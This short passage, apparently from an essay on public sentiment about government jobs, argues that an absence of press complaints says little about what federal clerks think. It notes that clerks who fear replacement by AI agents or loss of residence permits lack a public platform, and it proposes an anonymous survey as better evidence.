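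The domestic press does sometimes report criticism of government employment. Gulf Today, for example, reported complaints about vacant posts from members of the Federal National Council, but they were speaking in sessions of an official body. A clerk who thinks an AI agent will take her job has no such platform, and a foreign clerk may also fear losing her residence permit. An anonymous survey of federal employees would be much better evidence of what they think than the lack of complaints in the newspapers.
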